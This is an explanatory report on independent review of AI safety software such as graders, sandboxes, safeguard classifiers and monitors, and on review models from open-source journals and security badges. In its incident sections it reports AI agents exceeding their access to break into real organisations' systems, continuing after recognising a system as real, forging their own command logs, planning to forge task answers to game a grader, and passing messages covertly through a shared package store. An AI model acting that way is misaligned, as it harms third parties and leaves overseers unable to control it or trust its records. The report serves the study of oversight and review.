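# Independent review of AI safety software: checklists, issue templates and scoring criteria

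## What counts as independent review of AI safety software?

AI safety software is code used to test, contain, monitor or restrict AI systems. When a company states that its new model refuses dangerous requests, or lacks the skill to carry out an attack, the claim depends on programs that give the model tasks, score its output and keep it off real networks during testing. A fault in those programs can make a system look safer than it is, or let it do harm. Independent review means that people who did not build the software and do not depend on the result examine it. Open-source projects, security firms and safety engineers have long practised forms of it, but it is newer in AI. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, opened a collection of tests to outside contributors in 2024, Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* listed a lack of peer review among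 the drawbacks of each organisation keeping its benchmark code to itself.

### Five kinds of software and their faults

An evaluation suite is a collection of tests for models. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method that measure what an AI system can or will do. The grader decides whether a model's output counts as a success, and it may be a program, a person or another model. In *Inspect*, a widely used open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute, an evaluation consists of a dataset of questions with target answers, one or more "solvers" that put the questions to the model and collect its output, and a "scorer", Inspect's term for a grader. One sample question in its documentation asks where a woman will look for a sweater that she has moved to the pantry. Models answer such questions in free-form text, so a second model judges whether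 the reply matches the target.

Whether a faulty grader makes a model look safer or more dangerous than it is depends on what the test measures. In a test of whether a model refuses to help with a crime, a lax grader that accepts an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal makes the model look safer. A strict grader that marks a polite refusal as help because it mentions the crime makes the model look more dangerous. The effects are reversed in a test of whether a model can break into a practice network. A strict grader that rejects valid solutions makes the model look less capable, and so safer, than it is, while a lax grader that credits unfinished work exaggerates the threat. A reviewer therefore has to know whether an error makes the model look safer or more dangerous before judging how much it matters.

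A sandbox is a computing environment meant to isolate a system under test. Testers need one as soon as a model can run code. The UK AI Security Institute built its open-source Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit because existing sandboxes had limits, with some running Python code securely but keeping the model from using the internet or the file system. Such restrictions can spoil a test by denying the model tools it needs, which makes it look incapable of the task. If the isolation fails, though, the test can reach real systems.

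Safeguard classifiers label requests or answers as harmful or harmless so that the surrounding system can block the harmful ones. IBM's Granite Guardian is a family of such classifiers under an open-source licence. A classifier can mislabel harmless text as harmful or harmful text as harmless, and the code around it can fail too. If that code passes only the first message of a conversation to the classifier, the classifier can't catch harmful content in later messages, however well it scores on tests.

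A monitor watches a running system and raises an alert at suspicious behaviour. Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall, for instance, includes a component that checks the reasoning of an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through tools) for signs that someone has hijacked it. Faults in monitors are hard to notice because a broken monitor raises no alerts, and neither does a working monitor on a well-behaved system.

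Red-teaming tools attack a model to find its weak points before others do. The open-source scanner garak, which NVIDIA maintains, sends a model batches of hostile prompts and checks the replies for signs that an attack worked. If the prompts are outdated or the checks miss successful attacks, a vulnerable model looks robust.

Much of this code is shared, so a single fault can affect many users. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* that the companion collection to Inspect has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and a staff member of METR, another evaluation organisation, called Inspect central to METR's work. Sharing also means that more people read the code, and Inspect has had over 240 contributors. But contributors come to add something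 or to fix a problem they have run into, and nobody has asked them to look for faults elsewhere.

### Review, audit, evaluation and certification

Review, audit, model evaluation and certification are easy to confuse, but a sandbox can illustrate the differences. In a review, someone reads the sandbox's code and settings, tries to get out of it, and sends a list of faults to the maintainers, who are responsible for the project and decide what changes to make. An audit is more formal. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the sandbox, or the way a team runs it, meets criteria fixed beforehand. In a model evaluation, the tester puts a model inside the sandbox and measures what the model does, usually assuming that the sandbox works. In certification, a recognised body issues a certificate stating that a product or an organisation meets a published standard.

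The field uses terms such as "audit" loosely. OpenAI, for example, called its review of a benchmark it had produced itself an "audit". "Third party" can be even more confusing, because a firm that evaluates models for a developer is a third party with respect to the models but is not independent of the test environment it built.

Reviewers are not independent if they wrote the software or would be harmed by a bad finding, as a manager would be if a product launch depended on the test. A second team inside the same company can provide a useful check, but it is not independent because it shares the employer's interest in a good result. Payment from an interested company raises doubts about a reviewer's independence but doesn't by itself rule it out. For example, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions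 of a mathematics benchmark on which its own models are tested.

### The tools and terms of a review

Open-source projects do most of their work through issue trackers and pull requests. An issue tracker is a list, usually public, where users and developers record faults, questions and requests. Each entry, called an "issue", has its own discussion thread and stays open until someone resolves it. A pull request is a proposed change to the code. The maintainers see exactly which lines would change, comment on them, ask for corrections, and accept or decline the proposal. Often an issue describes a fault and a pull request contains the repair. Many projects provide an issue template, a form for new issues with set headings such as the software version, the steps that produce the fault and the result the reporter expected.

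A checklist is a fixed list of items that the reviewer must examine and answer one by one. For a sandbox, one item might read: "From inside the sandbox, try to reach an outside address. Did the attempt fail?" A finding is a fault that the reviewer records, along with its evidence and its severity, which is a rating of how bad the consequences are on a stated scale.

Scoring criteria, or a rubric, are written rules for what earns each score. Good rubrics have anchors, which are descriptions or examples that define particular scores. For isolation, a project might score zero if nobody has tested its outbound connections and two if the team has tested every path and kept the logs. Some criteria are gates, which a project must pass regardless of its other scores. A sandbox with an open path to the internet should fail, no matter how good its documentation is.

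A rubric is of little use if the score depends on who applies it. Inter-rater agreement measures how far different reviewers give the same score to the same thing, usually after a correction for chance. The correction matters because two reviewers who each pass nine projects in ten at random will agree on 82% of them on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement doesn't establish validity, which is whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, reviewers can agree perfectly on how tidy a project's code is without learning whether its grader works.

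### Tests that reached real organisations

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sandbox, an isolated test environment, through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, responded by reviewing its own cybersecurity tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, it reported three incidents, covering six of 141,006 runs, in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

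The tests set the models to find a hidden piece of text in a fictional company's network, and the instructions stated that there was no internet access. The test machines, in an environment run by the outside testing firm Irregular, were online, so no model had to break out to reach the internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two firms and a misconfiguration that neither had noticed. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic identified them only on 24 July, the day after it began its search. Two of the three affected organisations had not detected the intrusion, and Anthropic had yet to reach the third.

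Other developers had run tests with the same firm, Irregular. The following week Meta said that an Irregular misconfiguration had given one of its models internet access during an evaluation and that the model had exploited a weakness in a third-party service, as CTV News reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. OpenAI described a similar mistake, separate from the Hugging Face attack, in a post that Willison (2026) quoted on 5 August. Google was the last of the four developers to disclose a case, and Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, wrote that it had been one of the only AI labs yet to disclose a lapse. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had accessed three real companies in a test with Irregular in May and said that the model stopped each time it recognised a real company, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's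 Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Irregular treats all four developers' cases as one issue and says it told them in late July, as Constantin (2026) wrote in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' training, the harness being the code that runs a test. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, and part of Anthropic's account is evidence against it. In the four runs that hit the same organisation, the model's written reasoning shows that it had recognised the system as real and carried on, behaviour that a sealed sandbox would have contained but not corrected.

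The fault common to all the cases is ordinary, as are the precautions Anthropic says it missed: checking every path to the internet before the tests began, watching the logs as the tests ran, and reading the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. Irregular reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had believed a made-up company name in one scenario matched no real entity, but through human oversight the name matched a real internet domain. Looking up the name would have taken a minute, but the people who invented it had no reason to doubt it. The incidents cannot prove that an outside reviewer would have caught either mistake. Several sophisticated clients used Irregular's environments, yet the published accounts place the discovery in late July, so having more parties involved was not enough protection. Someone needed the specific task of testing the connection. Anthropic has since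 entered into talks with METR about a third-party review with access to all the transcripts.

### Errors in trusted test sets

Two well-known benchmarks show how long faults can remain in software that experts have already reviewed. One measures programming and the other mathematics, so neither is a safety test in the narrow sense, and they are relevant to AI safety software by analogy. The programming benchmark comes close to being a safety test, because OpenAI tracks programming ability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs.

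SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a set of real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, each paired with the pull request that resolved it. The model is given the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own fix, which must pass every hidden test to count as correct. Some of the original tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure that developers quoted when they released a model.

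In February 2026 OpenAI published a second examination, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked whatever they flagged. They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems, including 35.5% whose tests were too narrow and 18.8% whose tests were too wide. The other 5.1% had assorted faults. In one case of narrow testing, the task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type annotations, but the tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name failed. In one case of wide testing, the task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others.

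The 59.4% doesn't estimate the fault rate for the whole set, because OpenAI selected problems that its model had failed. But even if the other 362 are all sound, about 82 of the 500 problems (16%) were faulty despite each having passed three expert reviewers. These faults lower scores. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory, evidently because they were in its training data, and this raises scores. A single percentage doesn't show how far the two errors cancel out.

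OpenAI had advised other developers to move to a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It later reviewed that benchmark too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its advice. This time some tests were also too lax, covering so little of the requested feature that incomplete repairs could pass.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, has a simpler grader. A script compares the model's answer with the known solution, so the grade is reliable only if that solution is correct. At the launch, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) described peer review by expert mathematicians and a second review of a random subsample, which had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted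 review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human check would follow. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%, which matches the changelog's count of 135 problems corrected and 12 removed from an original 350.

The early estimate and the later count do not cover quite the same collection, because the benchmark grew in between, and "error" may have been defined more broadly in 2026 than in 2024. But the gap between 5% and 42% is too wide for definitions alone to explain. Most likely, the second reviewers in 2024 missed much of what the first reviewers had missed.

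In both cases, the organisation that produced the test set found the faults itself and published them, despite some damage to its reputation. This is to the credit of OpenAI and Epoch AI, and it weakens any claim that only outsiders can find such faults. But the corrections came when the producers chose to look again. Anyone could have checked the SWE-bench Verified tests, while outsiders could hardly have checked FrontierMath, because Epoch AI keeps all but twelve of the problems private so that they do not leak into training data.

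## How are outside reviewers asked, briefed and given access?

Outsiders seldom review AI safety software unless someone asks them to, because they often cannot see it and nobody pays them to look. Someone who writes a new evaluation may submit it to a shared collection, whose maintainers read the code before adding it. A developer may hire a firm or let investigators in after an accident, and a government or large customer may insist on an audit. Whoever requests the review also tends to frame the question and decide what the public learns.

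### Submitting code to a shared collection

Inspect Evals, the companion collection to Inspect, accepted new evaluations as pull requests until May 2026. Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, has managed it under contract to the UK AI Security Institute since January 2025. Many contributors were volunteers reimplementing published benchmarks in Inspect, and reviewers mainly checked whether each new version was faithful to the original.

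*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how Arcadia organised its volunteers into five-week cohorts, each with one technical project manager and five to ten engineers. After an introductory week, each volunteer wrote a plan covering the evaluation's scope, scoring and verification. The project manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before coding began and then reviewed a draft of the code. Volunteers also worked in pairs, running each other's evaluations on part of the data. Outside the cohorts, the maintainers posted issues naming the benchmarks they most wanted, answered questions from anyone who took one on, and reviewed the submitted code.

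Every submission went through automated tests. The project also read logs to confirm that a leading model or a person could complete the tasks. It then ran leading models on a sample of the questions and expected scores within 5% of those from the original code. Larger gaps were fairly common because authors often leave out details such as the exact model settings. To limit costs, contributors often tested a random 10–20% of the data, or as much as $100 would cover. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that such samples can miss rare but important cases.

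Comparing a copied benchmark's scores with the original's is a good way to find copying errors, but it does little to reveal flaws in the benchmark itself. If the original grader rejects valid answers, a faithful copy will reject them too, and the scores will match.

Review of this kind takes paid staff. In autumn 2025 Arcadia Impact asked donors for $50,000 to cover a funding gap. It had asked the Institute to raise its funding from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3, but the Institute's budget covered only 1.2. Arcadia Impact had promised contributors a first response to a pull request within three days. It estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to meet its response targets more than 80% of the time, and it was on course to have fewer than 45. Donors provided the $50,000.

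Contributors praised the speed of the reviews in statements that Arcadia collected for its funding appeal, but users were less happy. Drawing on feedback from six staff at the Institute and two at its American counterpart, Arcadia reported that users did not trust some implementations and ran their own checks, which duplicated effort. Some faults crashed the evaluation, while others went unnoticed, such as a badly configured tool or a model that had gamed the grader. Arcadia was raising money and had a reason to stress the shortfall, but it was also admitting faults in its own product.

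On 8 May 2026 Inspect Evals stopped accepting new evaluation code. In *About the Register*, the maintainers give two reasons why a single package of more than 120 evaluations could not keep growing. First, users need an evaluation to give the same results over time, but evaluations in one package share outside code, and locking that code to the version one evaluation needs can break another. Second, the maintainers saw no easy way to guarantee quality other than thorough checks, but requiring these for every submission created "unreasonable amounts of friction". They followed the example of Helm, a tool for installing server software, whose shared collection had also outgrown a single repository.

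An author now keeps the evaluation in their own repository and submits a short file that points to one commit, a fixed snapshot of the code with a 40-character identifier. According to Inspect Evals, a program then confirms that the file is complete, the repository is public, the commit exists and the name is free. Next, Claude examines the code to see whether each task exists and can run, whether the description matches what the code does, and whether the code does anything dangerous, such as stealing credentials or running a model's programs outside a sandbox. Authors can appeal Claude's objections and maintainers can waive them, but nobody can waive the program's checks.

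None of these checks shows that a task's scorer is correct. Claude confirms that the task has a scorer, but the author is responsible for whether it scores correctly. The project's guidance on validity and scoring used to be compulsory but is now advisory, and its checklist is for self-review. The maintainers plan to show users how closely each entry follows the guidance and are considering a minimum standard for inclusion.

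Users can therefore infer less from a listing than before. It means that someone, usually the author, has vouched for a particular commit. In 2024 Allaire had offered the shared collection partly as a remedy for missing peer review, and the register is a weaker remedy. Users lose less than it appears, because they were already rechecking the code themselves in 2025. They also now know exactly which version an entry refers to.

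Changes to code already in the collection still get the fuller review. Under Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, a contributor opens an issue describing the bug, writes a fix with tests, and tries the evaluation on a few samples. A language model reviews the change first, and a person reviews it within a couple of days. Contributors may use AI to write code, but they must review and test it themselves and answer human reviewers in their own words. The maintainers warn that reviewers cannot find every problem.

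### Commissioning an assessment

A company that commissions a review picks the reviewer and decides what to ask. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike. In an update of 29 July, OpenAI (2026) described their task as helping "to validate our understanding" of what its models had done inside its own network and Hugging Face's, and how others were affected. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, adds that the advisers helped identify changes in technology, policies and procedures.

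An adviser with such a brief starts from the client's account. A security firm is well placed to point out that a log contradicts the timeline, which is valuable. It has less reason to ask whether the test should have run at all, or whether tests that have caused no trouble have the same weakness.

OpenAI's arrangement is typical in that the client sets the terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) find in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessors of AI companies work from public information and public products. When a developer grants deeper access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the review's timing, scope and publication. A commissioned review can still be blunt and useful to the company that pays for it, but outsiders learn little from knowing only that it took place.

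The client can be someone other than the party under review. The UK AI Security Institute pays Arcadia to maintain evaluations that the Institute runs, so any fault the reviewers miss harms the Institute. A developer that pays for a review of its own test environment has more mixed interests, because a bad finding may delay a product.

### Investigating after an incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest public record of how outsiders got access. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, examined how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the same attack, and the report gives the terms of their access and their findings.

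Two METR staff members and one from Redwood, working under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI. The original visit was planned for two days, from 29 to 31 July. In their first report to OpenAI, they raised questions about how the company had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they noted that the data was incomplete, and they returned on 15 and 16 August to work with a fuller set. They published on 26 August.

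OpenAI gave the reviewers more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to a hidden message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI staff also answered the reviewers' questions. METR took no payment, in line with its standing policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000.

The later visits changed the investigators' understanding. The word "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the messages, and they first thought it was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and the fuller transcripts let them trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have published a less accurate account.

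OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators answered seven agreed questions. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. The scope also excluded whether these classifiers would have stopped the attack, though METR thinks they would likely have blocked many of the steps.

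The investigators relied on OpenAI's word for some facts within the scope. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. The company also attested that it had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, and that the investigators were missing no critical step between 26 June and 6 July, a period from which they saw only one transcript. They could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too.

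The records were suspect because the agents had tried to falsify their own logs. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands. All the cases it found were small trials and easy to spot, but it could not rule out that an agent had altered a log without leaving a trace.

The three investigators could not read all the material, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although about 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data for an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an agent's malicious change to a Hugging Face repository without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators expect that other errors remain, but judge that they could not have done the work in the available time without AI.

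OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information apart from the broad scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from over a hundred in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They also revised structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. A statement at the front certifies that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

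OpenAI chose the dates and could redact passages, which gives some reason to question the report's independence. The investigators partly concede this. They write in a footnote that they knew a difficult experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. The terms call for caution about what the report leaves out, but they give less reason to doubt what it includes, much of which is unflattering to OpenAI.

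Several of its findings concern faults in test software:

- OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another, but they shared a store of software packages that nobody had designed to keep users apart. They left messages there using only the permissions needed to install a package.
- The benchmark, ExploitGym, asks a model to break into a program through a specified weakness. Its authors estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken that way, and an impossible task drives an agent to look for ways to cheat.
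- The agents worked out how to forge the answer to any task within hours. They held back because they believed that the grader would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's grader had no such check, so a forged answer would have earned a perfect score.

OpenAI also had a warning. Agents gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June, and an outage on 4 July led to a security investigation. The company worked on the vulnerability that had allowed the access, moved to a fresh copy of the store and approved a restart on 7 July. The next day, agents were leaving messages in the new copy. A reviewer asked to pass a message from one sandbox to another might well have found this opening before the agents did.

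Soon after the attack became public, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder. Independent researchers would run those investigations or at least review them.

### When someone else demands the audit

All these reviews needed the consent of the party under review. A legal duty or a condition of sale would remove that choice. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could require audits of the AI companies they buy from, with stricter terms for fields such as health and defence. Governments could also settle how far insurance covers AI risks, which would give insurers a reason to ask for evidence. The paper also proposes a non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, that would set standards with government approval and could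 withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits.

Such a duty would fall on companies and might never cover a particular program. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer as a whole, including its computer systems, hardware and decision-making. They warn against "abstraction errors", or drawing a conclusion about the whole from a test of one part. For example, a model that passes every test may still be dangerous if its developer guards it badly.

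The opposite mistake is just as easy with safety software. An auditor can confirm that a company has a written policy on isolating test machines and that a manager signs off each test, without ever trying to open a connection from inside the sandbox. A law or pledge that aims to catch faults in software has to specify that the auditor will examine the graders, sandboxes and monitors. Otherwise the audit may become the "checkbox exercise" that Brundage and colleagues fear.

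### What the request has to settle

A review applies to the version the reviewer saw, so the request should name the version. For published code this can be a commit, as in the Inspect Evals register. A sandbox also needs its settings recorded, since the same code can be sealed on one machine and open to the internet on another. In the OpenAI case, the agents' information about ExploitGym came from its published paper, but OpenAI was running a grader that worked differently, so a reviewer who examined only the published benchmark would have examined the wrong grader.

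Reviews also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of them no longer holds, which may happen within days. Version numbers in Inspect Evals could serve this purpose. Contributors raise an evaluation's version number whenever a change could affect its results, so users would know to ask for a new review if the number is higher than the one on the old review.

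The request then needs claims that a reviewer could show to be false. "No program inside the sandbox can reach an outside address or another sandbox" gives the reviewer something specific to attempt, while "The sandbox is secure" is too vague. Because a developer may list only claims it expects to pass, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own measures and widen the scope when something unexpected turns up. A fixed list of claims, plus a few days for the reviewer to spend on anything suspicious, would serve both needs.

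The request should also state what is out of scope and why, and the final report should repeat those exclusions. METR did this, so readers can tell that nobody outside OpenAI assessed the switched-off classifiers in that investigation.

The less access reviewers have, the more they must take on trust. Brundage and colleagues list access to model internals, training processes, records of computing use and of decisions, and interviews with staff, in proportion to the audit's aim. For a single piece of safety software the list is shorter: the source code, the settings in use, the logs of past runs, a working copy to attack, and time with the people who run it. Each can reveal things the others miss. The code would not have shown that Anthropic and Irregular had different ideas about whether the test machines were online, but asking both firms might have. Logs can be wrong or, as in the OpenAI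 case, forged.

Brundage and colleagues grade the result using four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system.

- Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all developers of advanced models.
- Level 2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. They propose it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
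- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At the top level an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

The scale applies to audits of companies, but its distinction between statements the reviewer tested and statements the reviewer accepted is useful in any review, however small. In a report on a sandbox, the reviewer can make this distinction line by line. For example, "We tried 40 outside addresses from inside the sandbox and reached none" is a tested statement, while "the operator told us that production runs use the same settings" is an accepted one.

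If material is too sensitive to hand over, a company can show it to part of the team on its own premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. OpenAI similarly had the investigators work on site. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could summarise material that cannot be shared directly. METR's trouble with its AI analysts is a reason for caution, because a reviewer who sees only the summary cannot check it against the original.

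The METR team needed three times as many days as first planned, and got them because OpenAI chose to extend the invitation. A request can provide for a second visit from the start, so that the visit does not depend on goodwill after the reviewers have delivered unwelcome news.

Payment creates the best-known conflict of interest. An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, because the company can hire someone more lenient next year. To limit this, Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

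Taking no fee solves only part of the problem. METR took none, but it says its work relies on good relationships with the companies it investigates. A reviewer who needs a company's permission for access depends on that company, whoever pays. A right of access under law or contract would reduce that dependence.

Smaller conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a field where few people have the skills. Arcadia Impact publicly disclosed that one of the engineers it listed for Inspect Evals in 2025 was also contracting for Anthropic, whose models such evaluations test. Whoever requests a review should ask every reviewer for the same disclosure, and for details of any part they had in building the software.

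The right to publish is easiest to negotiate before anyone knows the findings. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the company a structured chance to correct factual errors, without undue influence on the conclusions. OpenAI's comments on the METR text went beyond factual corrections and led to changes in emphasis and tone. A request can state that the company may correct facts and mark secrets, that the reviewer decides everything else, and that the reviewer may publish after a fixed number of days whether or not the company has replied.

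### Confidential or open review

The public benefits from keeping some information confidential. A description of an unrepaired hole in a sandbox can be used to escape from it. Publishing private test questions, such as those of FrontierMath, would spoil them. Companies may also speak more openly to a reviewer who will not quote them. Brundage and colleagues add that interpreting many of the relevant details takes expertise, so publishing everything would not by itself give the public good grounds for trust.

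Open review lets people check the reviewer as well as the software, and it lets others learn from each finding. When staff at several institutes test the same evaluation privately, they repeat the same work and learn nothing from each other, which users of Inspect Evals complained about. Abbas and colleagues add that secrecy also makes it hard for the maintainers of a shared collection to get any results on private test sets, which organisations restrict in different ways. Abbas and colleagues propose a common, trusted protocol for access.

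Making code public does not ensure that anyone reviews it, however. Anyone could read the Inspect Evals code, yet silent failures still reached its users. According to Arcadia Impact, researchers write evaluations for papers, without high-stakes testing in mind, and have little incentive to do the slow work of quality control. A confidential review by someone with a brief and a week to spend may well uncover more problems than publishing the code would if nobody has a reason to inspect it.

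Most AI safety software projects don't need to make a single choice between publishing everything and keeping everything private. A grader's code can be public while its test questions stay private, and a reviewer can publish a sandbox fault once the maintainer has fixed it. When a full report can't be public, Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summarised or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Readers of the public version need to know whether the cuts changed the report's meaning. A signed statement from the reviewer, like the one at the front of METR's report, is an easy way to tell them. However, the statement covers only what the company removed from the text, not subjects the company kept off the list of questions.

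## Which earlier review processes offer a model?

Journals, security firms and safety engineers had to decide well before AI developers did who reviews software, what the reviewer checks and who sees the result. AI safety software shares traits with the software each of them handles. Much of it starts as research code, much of it is open source, and its faults can harm people who have never heard of it.

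### Peer review of research software

The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS) has published research software since May 2016. Authors submit a code repository with a short paper describing it, and reviewers mostly assess the code.

The review takes place in two public issues. In the first issue, a program called EditorialBot posts figures such as the number of lines of code while an editor checks whether the software is in scope and looks for reviewers. The editor then opens a second issue, where each reviewer has a copy of the same checklist and ticks each item once the software satisfies it. If an item fails, the reviewer explains why, often by opening an issue in the software's own tracker, and the author fixes the problem while the review is still open. Before acceptance, the author deposits the software in an archive.

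JOSS's *Review criteria* describe rating levels for many of the items. For tests, an automated suite that runs with each change is "good", and written steps that let a reviewer check the software by hand are "OK". Software that gives the reviewer no objective way to tell whether it works is unacceptable. Reviewers also have to install the software and confirm that its core functions work. They recommend acceptance, minor revisions or major revisions without adding up a score, and authors who need to make major revisions can take as long as they like.

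According to a post on the *Journal of Open Source Software Blog*, JOSS had received nearly 4,100 submissions. It had published about 2,700 and had 340 under review, so it had published roughly 72% of the submissions it had finished with. Many journals are far more selective, but a high rate makes sense when the aim is to fix software rather than rank it.

Until 2026, JOSS also required "substantial scholarly effort". Its earlier *Review criteria* set the minimum at about three months' work for one person, which reviewers judged from signs such as the project's age and its number of commits, authors and lines of code. AI coding tools have made those signs unreliable. *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future* (Smith, 2026) observes that code that once took three months can now take three days, or even three hours. Reviewers now look for research impact, thoughtful design and open development.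 Authors must explain their design decisions and disclose any use of generative AI. If they developed the software in private, they need at least six months of public history before submitting.

JOSS applied the new rules to submissions already waiting for a review, and Smith apologised to authors whose work no longer qualified. Some of the rules can also stop a review early. If a reviewer finds that a repository went public days before submission, they tell the editor straight away, and the editor can end the review.

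A commit history is still a proxy for effort, although Smith presents the change as a move away from such proxies. It is harder to fake than a line count because six months of public history takes six months to accumulate. But it shows only that a project has existed for a while, and a long-lived project can still have a bad grader.

rOpenSci, a community that reviews packages for the statistical language R, works in a similar way. The author fills in a submission template, an automated tool called pkgcheck covers many of the technical requirements, an editor completes a checklist, and volunteer reviewers discuss the code with the author, often at length. In February 2026 it responded to the same problem without narrowing its scope, because it often reviews software at an early stage. Under the policy in rOpenSci's *Software Review in the Era of AI*, authors who used generative AI describe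 how they used it and affirm that they have checked the output. Editors have a new checklist item on whether that description is good enough.

Disclosing AI use helps reviewers decide where to look. If authors say that a language model wrote the C code because they don't know C well, reviewers can check the tests for that part more closely. rOpenSci also worries that disclosure could make reviews patchy, since one reviewer may ignore tests that a tool wrote while another may be fascinated by them. Its larger worry is fairness to volunteers. The system has worked because reviewers' effort was in proportion to authors' effort, and rOpenSci doesn't want its volunteers to end up validating software that hardly anyone designed.

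Both bodies allow reviewers limited use of AI but require people to make the judgements. At JOSS, this covers every recommendation and every decision on whether a submission complies.

The public review record is the part most worth copying for AI safety software. Anyone can see who confirmed which item and what changed as a result, whereas a listing in the Inspect Evals register relies mainly on what the author reports. The checklist items are less useful for this kind of software. A grader with a licence, clear documentation, easy installation and a passing test suite would satisfy most of the JOSS checklist even if it marked one in twenty valid answers wrong. A reviewer who checked the core functions with a few sample runs probably wouldn't notice these errors.

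JOSS's new rules on history also suit AI safety software poorly. A team that writes a test for a new danger can't wait six months, and much of the safety software inside AI companies will never be public. JOSS can allow unlimited revisions because little depends on the date of publication, but a test that informs a model's release has a deadline.

### Badges and automated scores

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body under the Linux Foundation, runs two schemes that need no outside reviewer. For its Best Practices Badge, a maintainer answers questions about the project on a website, usually with a short justification or a link. A project can earn a passing, silver or gold badge. To pass, for example, maintainers must have responded to recent vulnerability reports within 14 days. For gold, someone other than the author must review at least half of proposed changes.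 The website can check some answers automatically, but most depend on the maintainer's honesty. The answers are public, so users can challenge any they know are wrong.

The other scheme, Scorecard, is a program that inspects a project's repository. According to *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022), OpenSSF launched it in November 2020 to reduce the manual work of judging a package's security. Scorecard runs 18 checks, such as whether the project reviews code before accepting it, and gives each a score from 0 to 10. The overall score is an average weighted by risk, with a weight of 10 for critical-risk checks, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. When the program can't find enough evidence for a check, it records −1 and leaves the check out of the average.

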